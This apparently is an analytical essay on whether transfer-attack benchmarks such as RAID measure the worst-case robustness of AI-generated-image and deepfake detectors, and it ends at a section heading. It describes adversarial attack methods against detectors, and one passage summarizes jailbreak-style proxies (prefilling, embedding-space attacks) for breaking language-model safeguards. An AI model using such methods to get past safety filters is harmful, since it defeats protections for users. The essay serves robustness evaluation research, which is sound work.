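To find out how many fragile detectors pass a transfer test, researchers have to run a transfer attack and a white-box attack on the same detectors at the same budget. Eddoubi and colleagues did this for the seven detectors they used to make RAID. Because all seven were fragile under both attacks, the comparison can't show whether a transfer score tracks robustness.

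### The seven detectors in RAID's pool

Eddoubi and colleagues attacked 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each of the four generators. For each detector, they computed one set of perturbations on that detector and a second set on the other six, both with ten steps of PGD. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, at a budget of 16/255.

| Detector | Direct attack | Leave-one-out attack | Gap (points) |
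|---|---|---|---|
| Cavia | 100.0 | 54.7 | 45.3 |
| Wang | 100.0 | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| DRCT (ConvNeXt) | 96.9 | 78.2 | 18.7 |
| Ojha | 100.0 | 86.5 | 13.5 |
| Corvi | 100.0 | 87.0 | 13.0 |
| DRCT (CLIP) | 100.0 | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| Koutlis | 93.7 | 94.3 | −0.6 |

The leave-one-out attack gave the right yes-or-no answer for all seven detectors. It pushed each one's AUROC below 0.5, and the direct attack left none above 0.05. The leave-one-out attack was much less reliable as an estimate of the direct result. Its scores were 17 points higher on average, but subtracting 17 points from every score would still leave the estimate for Cavia off by 28 points.

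The average gap also shrinks as the budget grows, from 29 points at 8/255 to 17 at 16/255 and 10 at 32/255. The direct attacks had almost no room to improve beyond 8/255, so the leave-one-out attacks caught up. Much of the agreement at 32/255 therefore occurs because either kind of attack can break nearly every detector in the pool at that budget.

A transfer test could still rank detectors correctly despite uneven gaps, but seven detectors are too few to tell. The correlation between the two columns of ASRs is about −0.3, so detectors that did worse under transfer tended to do slightly better under direct attack. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.57, and leaving out Koutlis alone moves the correlation to 0.05.

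A larger sample of similar detectors wouldn't help, because they differ too little in robustness for a transfer score to predict the differences. Five of the direct ASRs are exactly 100%, and the other two are lower only because the search missed adversarial examples that exist. At 8/255, the direct attack reached 99.2% on the ConvNeXt version of DRCT and 96.1% on Koutlis, so the true values at 16/255 must be at least that high. The step size was three times as large at 16/255, which may have made the search too coarse. On Koutlis, a leave-one-out attack with CWA reached 99.6% at 16/255. The true worst-case ASR is therefore at least 99.2% for all seven detectors.

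The oldest comparison for this kind of detector has the same limitation. Expressed as RAID's ASR, Carlini and Farid's 2020 results for the original Wang detector are 99.9% under direct attack and 77% under transfer. The 23-point gap is close to the 26.5 points for the retrained Wang detector in the table, but this may be a coincidence, because Carlini and Farid used one surrogate instead of six and attacked only the fakes. Their results established that a detector can fail badly under both attacks, but testing a single detector can't show whether the size of one failure predicts the size of the other.

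### Nine detectors outside the pool

Eddoubi and colleagues also tested RAID's released images on nine detectors outside the pool. They built four of these by training a linear classifier on the output of each of four existing networks: two versions of DINO, which learned from images without labels; ViT-Tiny, a very small transformer; and CoDE, which learned features for spotting generated images. The other five are recent detectors that other researchers had trained and released.

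| Detector | Training images | AUROC, clean | AUROC at 16/255 | ASR at 16/255 | ASR at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Reg | D³ | 0.85 | 0.75 | 12.6 | 17.8 |
| ViT-Tiny | D³ | 0.82 | 0.70 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | D³ | 0.85 | 0.73 | 14.7 | 21.8 |
| Effort | GenImage | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0 | 30.7 |
| AIDE | GenImage | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
| DDD | GenImage | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9 | 35.1 |
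| CoDE | D³ | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27.7 | 34.2 |
| DDA | MSCOCO, with matched fakes | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9 | 82.5 |
| OmniAID | GenImage | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1 | 87.9 |

The median ASR at 16/255 is 22%, compared with 87% in the leave-one-out tests. Seven of the nine detectors have a lower ASR than Cavia, the most resistant detector in the pool. Those seven keep an AUROC above 0.5 at 16/255, and five still do at 32/255.

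The difference probably arises because leaving out one detector usually leaves a similar one in the pool. The number of surrogates can't explain it, since the released images use seven and the leave-one-out attacks use six. For six of the seven detectors, perturbations from a single remaining surrogate reach an ASR of more than 90%. For Cavia, which has the lowest leave-one-out ASR, the best single surrogate reaches only 59.4%. Leave-one-out results therefore show what to expect from a new detector that closely resembles one in the pool, but they overstate the attack's strength against an unfamiliar design.

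Removing whole families would give a fairer test. For example, one could remove all three CLIP-based detectors, recompute the perturbations on the other four, and use them to attack each of the three. The single-surrogate results suggest that this attack would do much less damage than the 86.5% to 97.6% in the first table, though averaging over several surrogates might restore some of its strength.

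Sharing training data with the surrogates doesn't seem to make a detector more vulnerable to attacks made with them. All four detectors trained on D³ have ASRs under 28%, even though four of the surrogates also trained on it. The training set doesn't explain the spread among the outside detectors either. AIDE, Effort, DDD and OmniAID all trained on the part of GenImage made with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their ASRs range from 20.0% to 81.1%. Eddoubi and colleagues don't explain why OmniAID and DDA did so much worse than the rest.

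The test is conclusive for OmniAID and DDA, because their transfer AUROCs of 0.15 and 0.34 are upper limits on their worst-case AUROCs. For the other seven, the conclusion depends on how they would perform under direct attack, which Eddoubi and colleagues don't report for any of the nine. If direct attacks worked as well on all nine as they did on the detectors in the pool, the gaps between transfer and direct ASR would range from 19 points for OmniAID to 87 for DINOv2-Reg.

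In that case, the test would also have let through seven out of nine fragile detectors, if staying above an AUROC of 0.5 at 16/255 counts as a pass. In the earlier example, where 5% of detectors were robust and 30% of fragile ones passed, a pass meant a 15% chance of robustness. With seven out of nine fragile detectors passing, the chance is only

50 / (50 + 739) ≈ 0.06,

so a pass would barely change the tester's opinion. A stricter pass mark would help. If a detector had to keep its ASR below 16%, about the most that random noise caused on average in the pool, three of the nine would pass and the chance would be about 14%.

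### Direct attacks on similar detectors

Other research makes it likely that most of the nine would do badly under a better-matched attack. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors with a frozen backbone, meaning that the detector's makers leave a large pretrained network's weights unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. The attacker knows which backbone the detector uses but doesn't have the classifier, which makes this a gray-box attack.

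Musso and colleagues varied what the attacker gets wrong about the rest of the detector: its training images, the alterations made to them during training, the type of classifier, and the amount of training data. The attack's success rate stayed high in every case, and in several it caused about as many misclassifications as white-box attacks do. This fits the earlier chain-rule argument that two detectors on the same frozen network share most of what determines their gradients.

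According to Eddoubi and colleagues, the backbones in that study include CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. RAID's two DINO detectors are linear classifiers on pretrained backbones of the same kind. Their ASRs of 12.6% and 14.7% are therefore more likely due to the lack of a DINO surrogate in the pool than to real robustness. This is an inference from one set of detectors to another, and attacking the two DINO detectors directly would settle it.

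Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, also found state-of-the-art detectors "highly vulnerable" to adversarial examples, in a study that aimed to test outside the controlled conditions of most earlier evaluations. They report one exception, a defence that improved a detector's robustness by using robust CLIP features (features from a version of CLIP made to resist perturbations). This matters for validation because it means detectors of AI-generated images don't all have to collapse to the same degree, although all seven in RAID's pool do collapse.

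A surrogate and target can also match because they share a method. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied three reconstruction-based detectors that use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image. The attack perturbs a fake to increase its reconstruction error, so that the detector takes it for a real photograph. The perturbations transferred across the three detectors, which Demchenko and colleagues attribute to the detectors' shared principle.

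None of RAID's surrogates measures reconstruction error, so a good RAID score would be weak evidence that a reconstruction-based detector is robust. Examples made against another reconstruction-based detector could quickly reveal the weakness. These findings are not entirely independent of RAID, since Ricker and Fischer also co-wrote the RAID paper and the study by Mavali and colleagues.

### Classifiers with different levels of robustness

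Ordinary image classification has many models whose robustness differs by known amounts. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by the accuracy they keep under AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues attacked nine of these classifiers, all for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used AutoAttack and a range of black-box methods on 5,000 images, with a budget of 4/255. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images on which the attack changes the model's answer.

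AutoAttack succeeded on 25% to 51% of images across the nine models. None of the ten transfer attacks, which used only surrogate models, succeeded on more than 3%. The best transfer attack on each model found about a tenth to a thirtieth as many failures as AutoAttack. The least robust model, a ResNet-18, changed its answer on half the images under AutoAttack and on 2.3% under the best transfer attack. These transfer scores therefore can't be used to estimate worst-case robustness.

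Transfer scores work better as a ranking, with one large exception. MI-FGSM is a common transfer attack that adds momentum to the iterated gradient steps of PGD. On eight of the nine models, the published success rates of MI-FGSM and AutoAttack have a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. Adding the ninth model lowers the correlation to 0.30.

The ninth model is an ensemble that mixes the outputs of a defended and an undefended network. AutoAttack had its lowest success rate on this model, at 25.5%, while MI-FGSM had its highest, at 2.0%. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the undefended network makes the ensemble vulnerable to perturbations from undefended surrogates. If so, the relatively high transfer score reflects the ensemble's similarity to the surrogate more than its overall weakness.

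Success rates this low also make rankings of models with similar scores unreliable. MI-FGSM's rates on two of the models, 1.28% and 1.34%, differ by about three images out of 5,000. AutoAttack's rates on the same two models are almost eight percentage points apart.

Square Attack ranked the models much better than the transfer attacks did. It put the seven individual ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin models in the same order as AutoAttack, with between a third and two-fifths of AutoAttack's success rate on each. But it queries the target up to 1,000 times per image, and the two results aren't independent because Square Attack is one of AutoAttack's four components. The comparison still suggests that the transfer attacks ranked the models less well because they lack information about the target.

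### Changing the surrogate

An attacker without access to the target can still choose a surrogate that resembles it. Djilani and colleagues repeated the transfer attacks with a defended WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate instead of an undefended one. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded, for AutoAttack and for MI-FGSM from each surrogate.

| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM, undefended surrogate | MI-FGSM, defended surrogate |
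|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, defended | 50.5 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Swin-L, defended | 26.0 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L, defended | 26.0 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| Ensemble, half defended | 25.5 | 2.0 | 7.6 |

Switching from the undefended surrogate to the defended one makes the ensemble look like the strongest of the four models instead of the weakest, which agrees with AutoAttack. The rest of the ranking then also matches AutoAttack's, except for Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which neither test can separate.

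With the defended surrogate, the gaps also became more even. AutoAttack's success rate was 2.7 to 4.1 times MI-FGSM's, compared with 13 to 52 times with the undefended surrogate. More even gaps make a ranking more reliable, even when the transfer scores are still far from the true values. Across all the attacks Djilani and colleagues compared, including two that also query the target, defended surrogates raised success on defended targets by an average of about 6.5 percentage points.

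More computation does not make up for an unsuitable surrogate. At the much larger perturbation budget of 16/255, five times as many steps raised MI-FGSM's success rate against a defended ResNet-50 only from 10.5% to 12.7%.

However, attacks built on a defended surrogate can transfer poorly to undefended models. MI-FGSM's success rate against an undefended ResNet-50 fell from 51.6% with the undefended surrogate to 16.0% with the defended one. That is barely above the 12.4% for the defended ResNet-18, so a test set built only on the defended surrogate would make the two models look about equally robust. Keeping the higher of the two success rates for each model solves the problem. The undefended ResNet-50 then scores 51.6%, and the four defended models follow in the order given by the last column.

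This result supports the earlier suggestion to add adversarially trained detectors to RAID's surrogates, preferably in a separate split of images. The evidence is thin because it comes from a post hoc analysis of five classifiers. Detectors also have two classes where ImageNet has 1,000, and the budget here is 4/255 rather than 16/255. But the experiment is the clearest demonstration in these studies that changing the surrogates can turn a misleading ranking into a roughly correct one.

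### A measure of the gap

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) varied only the relationship between surrogate and target, to test whether the gap depends on how closely they are related. The experiments used networks that recognize digits and small photographs, with the surrogate trained on one dataset and the target on another. Some targets started from random weights, some started from the surrogate's weights and were trained further (fine-tuning), and some shared only a common ancestor with the surrogate.

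They summarize the gap as

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w,

where a_b is the target's accuracy under the transfer attack and a_w its accuracy under a white-box attack. If the white-box attack leaves an accuracy of 50% and the transfer attack leaves 80%, γ is 0.6. A value near zero means that the transfer attack did nearly as much damage as the direct one.

In one test, the surrogate learned handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, and the target learned from 74 images in another collection. At the largest budget, the transferred examples reduced accuracy to 17.5% for the fine-tuned target and to 70.6% for the target that shared an ancestor with the surrogate. The target trained from random weights stayed above 80%. The surrogate's dataset, the attack and the test images were the same each time, so most of the difference in accuracy came from the relationship between the networks.

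A direct attack reversed the transfer test's ranking. On all five pairs of datasets, the fine-tuned targets resisted the direct attack better than those trained from random weights. On one pair, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 50.9% to 85.0%. A buyer who relied on the transfer test would have chosen the network more vulnerable to direct attack.

Zhang, Song and colleagues used a weak direct attack, however, the one-step fast gradient sign method. For the fine-tuned digit network, γ fell below zero, a sign that this attack had missed the worst case. A multi-step attack might have broken all the targets and removed the reversal. The study still shows that changing only how closely the source and target models are related can move a transfer score from above 80% to below 20%.

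γ is also a poor fit for fragile detectors because it divides by the white-box result. A fall from 31% to 1% gives a γ of 30, while a fall from 80% to 50% gives 0.6, though both are falls of 30 points. With RAID's AUROCs in place of accuracies, γ would be undefined for the five detectors whose AUROC under direct attack is 0.00. The difference in AUROC is easier to interpret.

### A proxy checked against the expensive test

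Research on language models offers a better example of how to check a cheap test. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, wanted to predict how often a collection of expensive attacks would succeed against a model without running the attacks. They tried three cheaper tests:

- Direct prompting, in which the tester simply makes the harmful request.
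- Prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue.
- Embedding-space attacks, which use gradients to alter the vectors that represent the words, instead of the words themselves.

Direct prompting and the embedding-space attacks predicted the success of the full collection well, with about a thousandth of the computation. The linear correlation was 0.87, which means a straight line would account for about three-quarters of the variation between models. The rank correlation was 0.94.

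The tester runs each of these tests on the target itself, so the results don't depend on how closely a surrogate resembles the target, as they would in a transfer attack. The correlations therefore aren't evidence for RAID. But the same validation method applies to transfer attacks, and one finding is encouraging for low-compute tests in general. Beyer and colleagues found direct prompting to be a useful predictor despite its low success rate. A proxy doesn't have to break many models, as long as it succeeds more often on those that the compute-heavy attacks break.

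Transfer tests could be useful for ranking detectors if a detector with an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% were reliably weaker than one with an ASR of 20%. The RobustBlack results show that this isn't a safe assumption, because a single ensemble disrupted the ranking of nine models.

### What a proper validation would need

To validate RAID as a way to rank detectors or estimate their robustness, researchers would first need detectors that differ in worst-case robustness. The robust-CLIP detector from Mavali and colleagues is one candidate. Researchers could make others by training the same detector several times on adversarial examples with different budgets, such as 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They would need to repeat this on several backbones, because differences between backbones are the main reason the gap between transfer and white-box results is uneven.

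The test detectors would also have to be as unfamiliar to the attack as a new user's detector. The surrogate pool should contain no close relative of any test detector, and nobody should tune the step size on the test detectors. Reporting results for familiar and unfamiliar families separately would be useful, since the gap between 22% and 87% in RAID suggests they may need different interpretations.

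Ten-step PGD is too weak a white-box reference. It fell short on two of RAID's seven fragile detectors, and it is more likely to fail on defended ones. The reference should be the worst result from several long attacks on the detector's raw score, including Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, in case the detector's gradients are useless. Any transferred image that does more damage than these attacks should also count towards the worst case. The transfer and white-box tests should use the same images, budget and definition of success.

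The correlation between transfer and direct results is also uncertain when few detectors are tested. If nine detectors gave a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.96, so the test could be nearly useless or nearly perfect. Raising the lower end to 0.5 would take about 16 detectors. Sixteen variants of one backbone would not be enough, because their errors would probably be similar.

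A high correlation between transfer and worst-case AUROCs would support ranking detectors by transfer score, but not using that score to estimate worst-case AUROC. If three detectors had transfer AUROCs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and worst-case AUROCs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation would be 1, but each transfer score would be 0.6 too high as an estimate. To justify estimates, researchers would have to fit the relationship on some detectors, predict the worst-case AUROC of detectors from other families, and report the errors. For screening, the important figure is the share of fragile detectors that pass at a stated threshold.

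A small version of this study could begin with the nine outside detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues report that their own attack took about 70 minutes per detector. At that speed, ten steps of PGD on all nine would take roughly ten hours on one A100. If all nine collapsed, the result would again be useless for testing a ranking, but it would give the first measured value for the share of fragile detectors that pass. A hundred-step attack on 16 detectors would take about 190 hours at the same rate, less than the 288 GPU-hours that retraining RAID's four surrogates may have needed, although training the defended detectors would take additional time.

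## How a detector can pass and still be vulnerable

Seven of the nine detectors outside RAID's pool kept an AUROC above 0.5 at 16/255, probably in part because their backbones were unlike those of the surrogates. A fragile detector can also pass because it has a defence that the attack didn't take into account, because it alters each image before classifying it, or because its makers trained it on examples like those in the test.

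### Attacks that ignore the defence

The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied each guard an image classifier, so an attacker has to fool the classifier without setting off the detector. They tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists and attacks only the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have its parameters. This attacker trains a similar detector, attacks that one and transfers the result.
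- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters and attacks the classifier and detector together.

A ready-made test set is closest to the zero-knowledge attack, because its makers didn't know what defences later detectors would have. Even against this attack, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed. Others did very well, including one by Grosse and colleagues that retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge examples. But the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded on every digit, with changes only 10% larger on average than those that fool an undefended classifier.

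For the limited-knowledge attack, Carlini and Wagner split the training digits in half and trained a defended model on each half. They generated adversarial examples against one model and tested them on the other, where 98% succeeded. Like the zero-knowledge attacker, this attacker did not have the target model's parameters. The main difference was that its surrogate included the defence.

The transferred changes were more than twice as large as those in the direct attack (5.3 against 2.26, measured by Euclidean length). But transferring an attack between two undefended models already took changes of 5.1, so the defence added only about 4%. A test that allowed only small changes might still have missed this weakness.

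The most resistant of the ten detectors runs the classifier 30 times with different units randomly switched off, and flags an input if the answers vary too much. It caught 95% of zero-knowledge examples on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by combining the classifier and detector into one function, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples because this function was badly scaled for gradient descent. They then averaged the loss over many fixed choices of switched-off units, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than for an undefended classifier, though they were still imperceptible. The defence made attacks harder, but much less so than the 95% detection rate suggests.

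A detector can also pass because of a quirk of the dataset. One of the ten looked for unusual statistical components in the image and worked well on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the original digits and slightly above zero in typical adversarial examples. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, the method found no difference between ordinary and adversarial images.

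Uesato and colleagues found an even larger gap in a detector that uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is. The detector caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made without regard to it, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images. When they added a penalty for improbable images to the attack's loss, the detector caught none of the new examples, which were more probable under the generative model than the originals.

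None of RAID's seven surrogates has a separate component for spotting perturbations. A vendor who adds one could therefore get a much better RAID score without making the system harder for an informed attacker to fool.

### Defences that change the input

Some defences process an image x before passing it to the original model m, for example by compressing or denoising it. Let t be this processing step. An attack computed on m alone finds a perturbation δ that makes m(x + δ) wrong, but the defended system computes m(t(x + δ)). If t removes δ, the attack fails. A different perturbation that survives t may still succeed, but the attack isn't optimised to find one.

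Blurring is the simplest case. Suppose the perturbation is a checkerboard that raises one pixel by ε and lowers the next by ε. A blur that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 block shrinks the change to ε/9, because five of the nine changes have one sign and four have the other. If the attacker instead raises a whole region by ε, the blur leaves the change intact except at the region's edges. Carlini and Wagner tested this kind of blur, and it undid 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples. They then attacked the network with the blur included as an extra layer, and the changes they needed were no larger than without it.

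Uesato and colleagues tested four such defences on image classifiers. They first repeated the kind of evaluation the defences' inventors had used, then attacked the whole system. The percentages show accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Images and budget | Original type of evaluation | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
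| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% |

The original evaluations of three of the four used examples transferred from the undefended classifier. The denoising network had won a 2017 competition against over 100 attacks, whose creators didn't know which defence they were attacking. The denoiser and classifier together form one differentiable network, and ordinary PGD on that network was enough to break the defence.

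The evaluation of random resizing was more careful, because its surrogate averaged 21 fixed versions of the defended model and so took account of the defence. The model still kept 36% accuracy, but this fell to about 1% when Uesato and colleagues drew new random settings at every step of the attack. The first attack may have overfitted to its 21 versions.

Uesato and colleagues say the tester should ask whether the evaluation would find adversarial examples if there were any. A transfer test made on the undefended model m often would not, because even an unlimited search on m may miss the weaknesses of the system that applies t first.

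### What JPEG compression does to RAID's attack

Eddoubi and colleagues applied several common operations to images from their leave-one-out attack before passing them to the detector. For resizing, they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again. For JPEG compression, they saved the images at quality 75. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, at 16/255.

| Detector | No processing | Random flip | JPEG | Resized |
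|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 73.5 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 27.4 |
| Corvi | 87.0 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 60.9 |
| DRCT (ConvNeXt) | 78.2 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 34.2 |
| Cavia | 54.7 | 54.2 | 55.6 | 3.2 |
| DRCT (CLIP) | 97.6 | 94.1 | 55.3 | 4.4 |
| Ojha | 86.5 | 78.6 | 45.2 | 13.0 |
| Koutlis | 94.3 | 91.2 | 67.2 | 52.5 |

Compression hardly weakens the attack on the four convolutional detectors, but it cuts the ASR on the three CLIP-based ones from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. De Rosa and colleagues' frequency results would suggest the opposite, because JPEG mostly discards fine detail. The reason may be training: the Wang and Corvi detectors learned from images processed in many ways, so they may rely on traces that survive compression, and changes to those traces would survive too. Eddoubi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

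An operator could easily misread this table as evidence that adding a compression or resizing step hardens a detector. Compressing the attacked images raises the Ojha detector's AUROC from 0.12 to about 0.5, and shrinking them restores almost all of Cavia's performance.

But the attack was computed without either step. For an attacker who expects processing, Eddoubi and colleagues point to a method called Expectation over Transformation, which looks for the perturbation that solves

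maximize the average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) over likely operations t, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

At each step, the attacker processes the current image in one or more random ways and averages the resulting gradients. Uesato and colleagues used the same idea to defeat random resizing. Their JPEG result also shows that a transfer attack can overstate robustness, although they tested an ordinary classifier rather than a detector. With compression at quality 75, the classifier kept 15% accuracy under a transfer attack, but none when the attack included the compression.

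A detector with a compression step is therefore a new detector, and its transfer score is again only an upper limit on its worst-case performance. The figures in the table still help predict what happens when an attacker who didn't plan for recompression posts a RAID-style image on a site that recompresses uploads.

Shrinking an image to 64 by 64 pixels also discards fifteen-sixteenths of its pixels, so an operator would need to check how much this harms detection on unattacked images.

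### Training on other models' adversarial examples

On large datasets, developers often save time in adversarial training by computing the examples with a single gradient step. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the model can then reduce its loss by weakening the attack, since the examples come from the model itself. Small bends in the loss surface near each training image make the single step point in a poor direction. According to the abstract, the model learns to generate weak perturbations instead of defending against strong ones.

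Their solution was to take the examples from other models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the procedure. The developer trains several reference classifiers, runs a one-step attack on each of them for every training image, and trains the new model on the resulting examples. The reference classifiers don't change, so training the new model can't weaken the examples. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), each training batch also takes less computation than in standard adversarial training, but the model takes longer to converge and ends up slightly less accurate.

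This method trains a model to do well on transfer tests. If d is a change computed on a reference model, training reduces the loss L(f(x + d), y), which is what a transfer test measures. Training reduces the maximum loss over all permitted changes only if d is close to the worst change for the new model f. One-step attacks on other models approximate that worst change with little compute, but the approximation isn't guaranteed to be good.

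The transfer results were excellent at first, and the most robust model that Tramèr and colleagues trained won the first round of the 2017 competition. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that an attack can still get around the defence by taking a small random step before its gradient step. A later version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* adds that more elaborate black-box attacks had since transferred much better and reduced the models' accuracy. The early results had therefore overstated the models' resistance even to attackers without access to the models.

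### Adversarially trained deepfake detectors

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested a similar defence on five detectors of manipulated faces. (The acronym DUMB refers to possible differences between the attacker's and defender's datasets, models and class balance.) They trained each detector from scratch on data in which 20% of the images were adversarial examples. They generated these examples with three attacks: PGD; the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM); and FPBA, which alters both pixels and frequencies and was designed for this kind of detector. The perturbation budget was 9/255.

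All training used the FaceForensics++ dataset. The tests used new images from that dataset and images from Celeb-DF, which contains a different kind of face swap. The table gives the average percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified. "Same design" means the surrogate had the same architecture as the detector under test.

| Training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other designs | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, other designs |
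|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| With PGD examples | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| With all three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| With all three attacks on every surrogate | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

On images from the other dataset, the detectors trained with all three attacks misclassified slightly more attacked images than the ordinary detectors did. A buyer who saw only the first column would miss this and conclude that the training had nearly solved the problem.

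Serrano and colleagues label the same-design tests "white box", which is misleading for the retrained detectors. They computed every test example on the ordinary versions of the five detectors and reused those examples after retraining. The 1.1% therefore comes from transferring examples from a detector's ordinary version to its retrained version. Nobody attacked the retrained detectors directly, so their worst-case robustness is unknown.

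Some of the error on Celeb-DF may not be caused by the attacks. The detectors' AUC on clean Celeb-DF images was only 0.80 to 0.83, compared with about 0.95 on FaceForensics++, so they would misclassify many of these images even without an attack. The published rates don't separate those errors from the ones the perturbations caused. The comparison between rows is safer, because adversarial training slightly raised clean AUC on Celeb-DF but mostly did not reduce errors under attack.

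Training on one attack also gave little protection against another. When the surrogate had the same design, detectors trained on FGSM examples misclassified at most 1.4% of new FGSM examples but 7.9% to 72.0% of PGD examples. Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third, which succeeded on 30% to 36% of images.

If a detector's makers trained it on examples from one of RAID's splits, or on examples computed the same way, its score on that split is weak evidence of how well it resists other attacks. A tester should therefore ask what adversarial examples were in the training data. A test that used a different attack algorithm and images from a different source would be more demanding.

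### Public test sets age, and developers can train on them

RAID's images are public, so anyone can train on them. A developer might do so deliberately to get a better score, or by accident after collecting images from the web.

Such a detector might learn to infer the true label from the perturbation. RAID's attack pushes fake images towards "real" and real images towards "fake", so the direction of the perturbation depends on the true label. A detector that recognized the direction could rank every attacked image correctly without using any evidence from the generator. Nobody has reported a detector doing this with RAID, but a tester can check for it with the control described earlier, which subtracts each perturbation from the original image instead of adding it. An ordinary detector should do at least as well on the reversed images as on the attacked ones, while a detector that infers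 the label from the perturbation would tend to get the reversed ones wrong.

Developers can also fit a detector to the test without training on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a detector that are all equally weak in the worst case, and the gap between transfer AUROC and worst-case AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.10 across versions. If the team publishes the version with the best RAID score, the score will be measured correctly, but that version's gap will be about 0.19 larger than average.

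Test sets also go out of date. Eddoubi and colleagues say that RAID needs frequent updates as new image generators appear. They plan to add generators periodically and release new versions, but the plan does not mention new surrogate detectors. Their results suggest that old surrogates may be a bigger problem than old generators. For six of the seven detectors, the attack worked about as well on images from 11 other generators, whereas whether an attack works often depends on the surrogate.

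Old adversarial examples can still expose weaknesses in a new detector. OmniAID, published in 2026, is newer than any of the surrogates, yet it did worst of the nine outside detectors on RAID's images. But a pass is weaker evidence of robustness the more a detector's design differs from the surrogates' designs.

Text filters have the same problem. 2025 research on language models found that tests using fixed sets of attacks had greatly understated how often such filters fail.

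### A detector that 15% of transferred attacks got past

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, drew a strong conclusion from a good transfer result. Their detector protects a CIFAR-10 classifier against adversarial patches covering at most 6.25% of the image. It denoises the image, subtracts the result from the original, and uses a small network to check the difference for traces of a patch. It also flags images that the classifier classifies with low confidence.

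For the transfer test, Arvinte and colleagues trained a substitute detector on the real detector's decisions until the two agreed on 98% of validation images. They then attacked the substitute and the classifier together, using 40 patch positions on each of 256 images. Every patch fooled the classifier, but only 15.22% also got past the real detector. They concluded that their method "resists the transfer of high-confidence examples".

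The conclusion is fair for this one attack. The substitute was also a better surrogate than a ready-made set can offer, because it imitated the target. But 15.22% is a lower limit on how often attacks can succeed, and an attack with a different substitute or a better search could succeed more often.

The white-box tests in the same paper show how much the method of counting matters:

| Attack on the detector and classifier | Success, average over positions | Images with at least one successful position |
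|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the substitute | 15.22% | not reported |
| White-box, size of change limited | 22.82% | 72.65% |
| White-box, any change within the patch | 32.05% | 87.8% |

The transfer test wasn't far off for an average position, where the white-box rates are only about one and a half to two times as high. The difference between an average position and the best of 40 is larger, and an attacker who can choose where to put the patch cares about the best position. For the transfer attack, the share of images with at least one successful position is at least 15.22% and could be much higher. The white-box figures are also lower limits, because Arvinte and colleagues tried only 40 of 676 possible positions. They think a full search would probably succeed on every image.

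Their zero-knowledge test shows the same effect. The detector had an AUC of 0.9999 against patches of unlimited strength made without regard to it. But when the attacker could try many positions on each image, the detector at its default setting caught the patch in every position for only 8% of the images. A stricter setting raised this to about half but also wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary images.

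So the 15.22% is evidence that most patches made on this substitute fail at a randomly chosen position, but most images may still be vulnerable, even to an attacker who has only the substitute.

### When a transfer attack is the realistic threat

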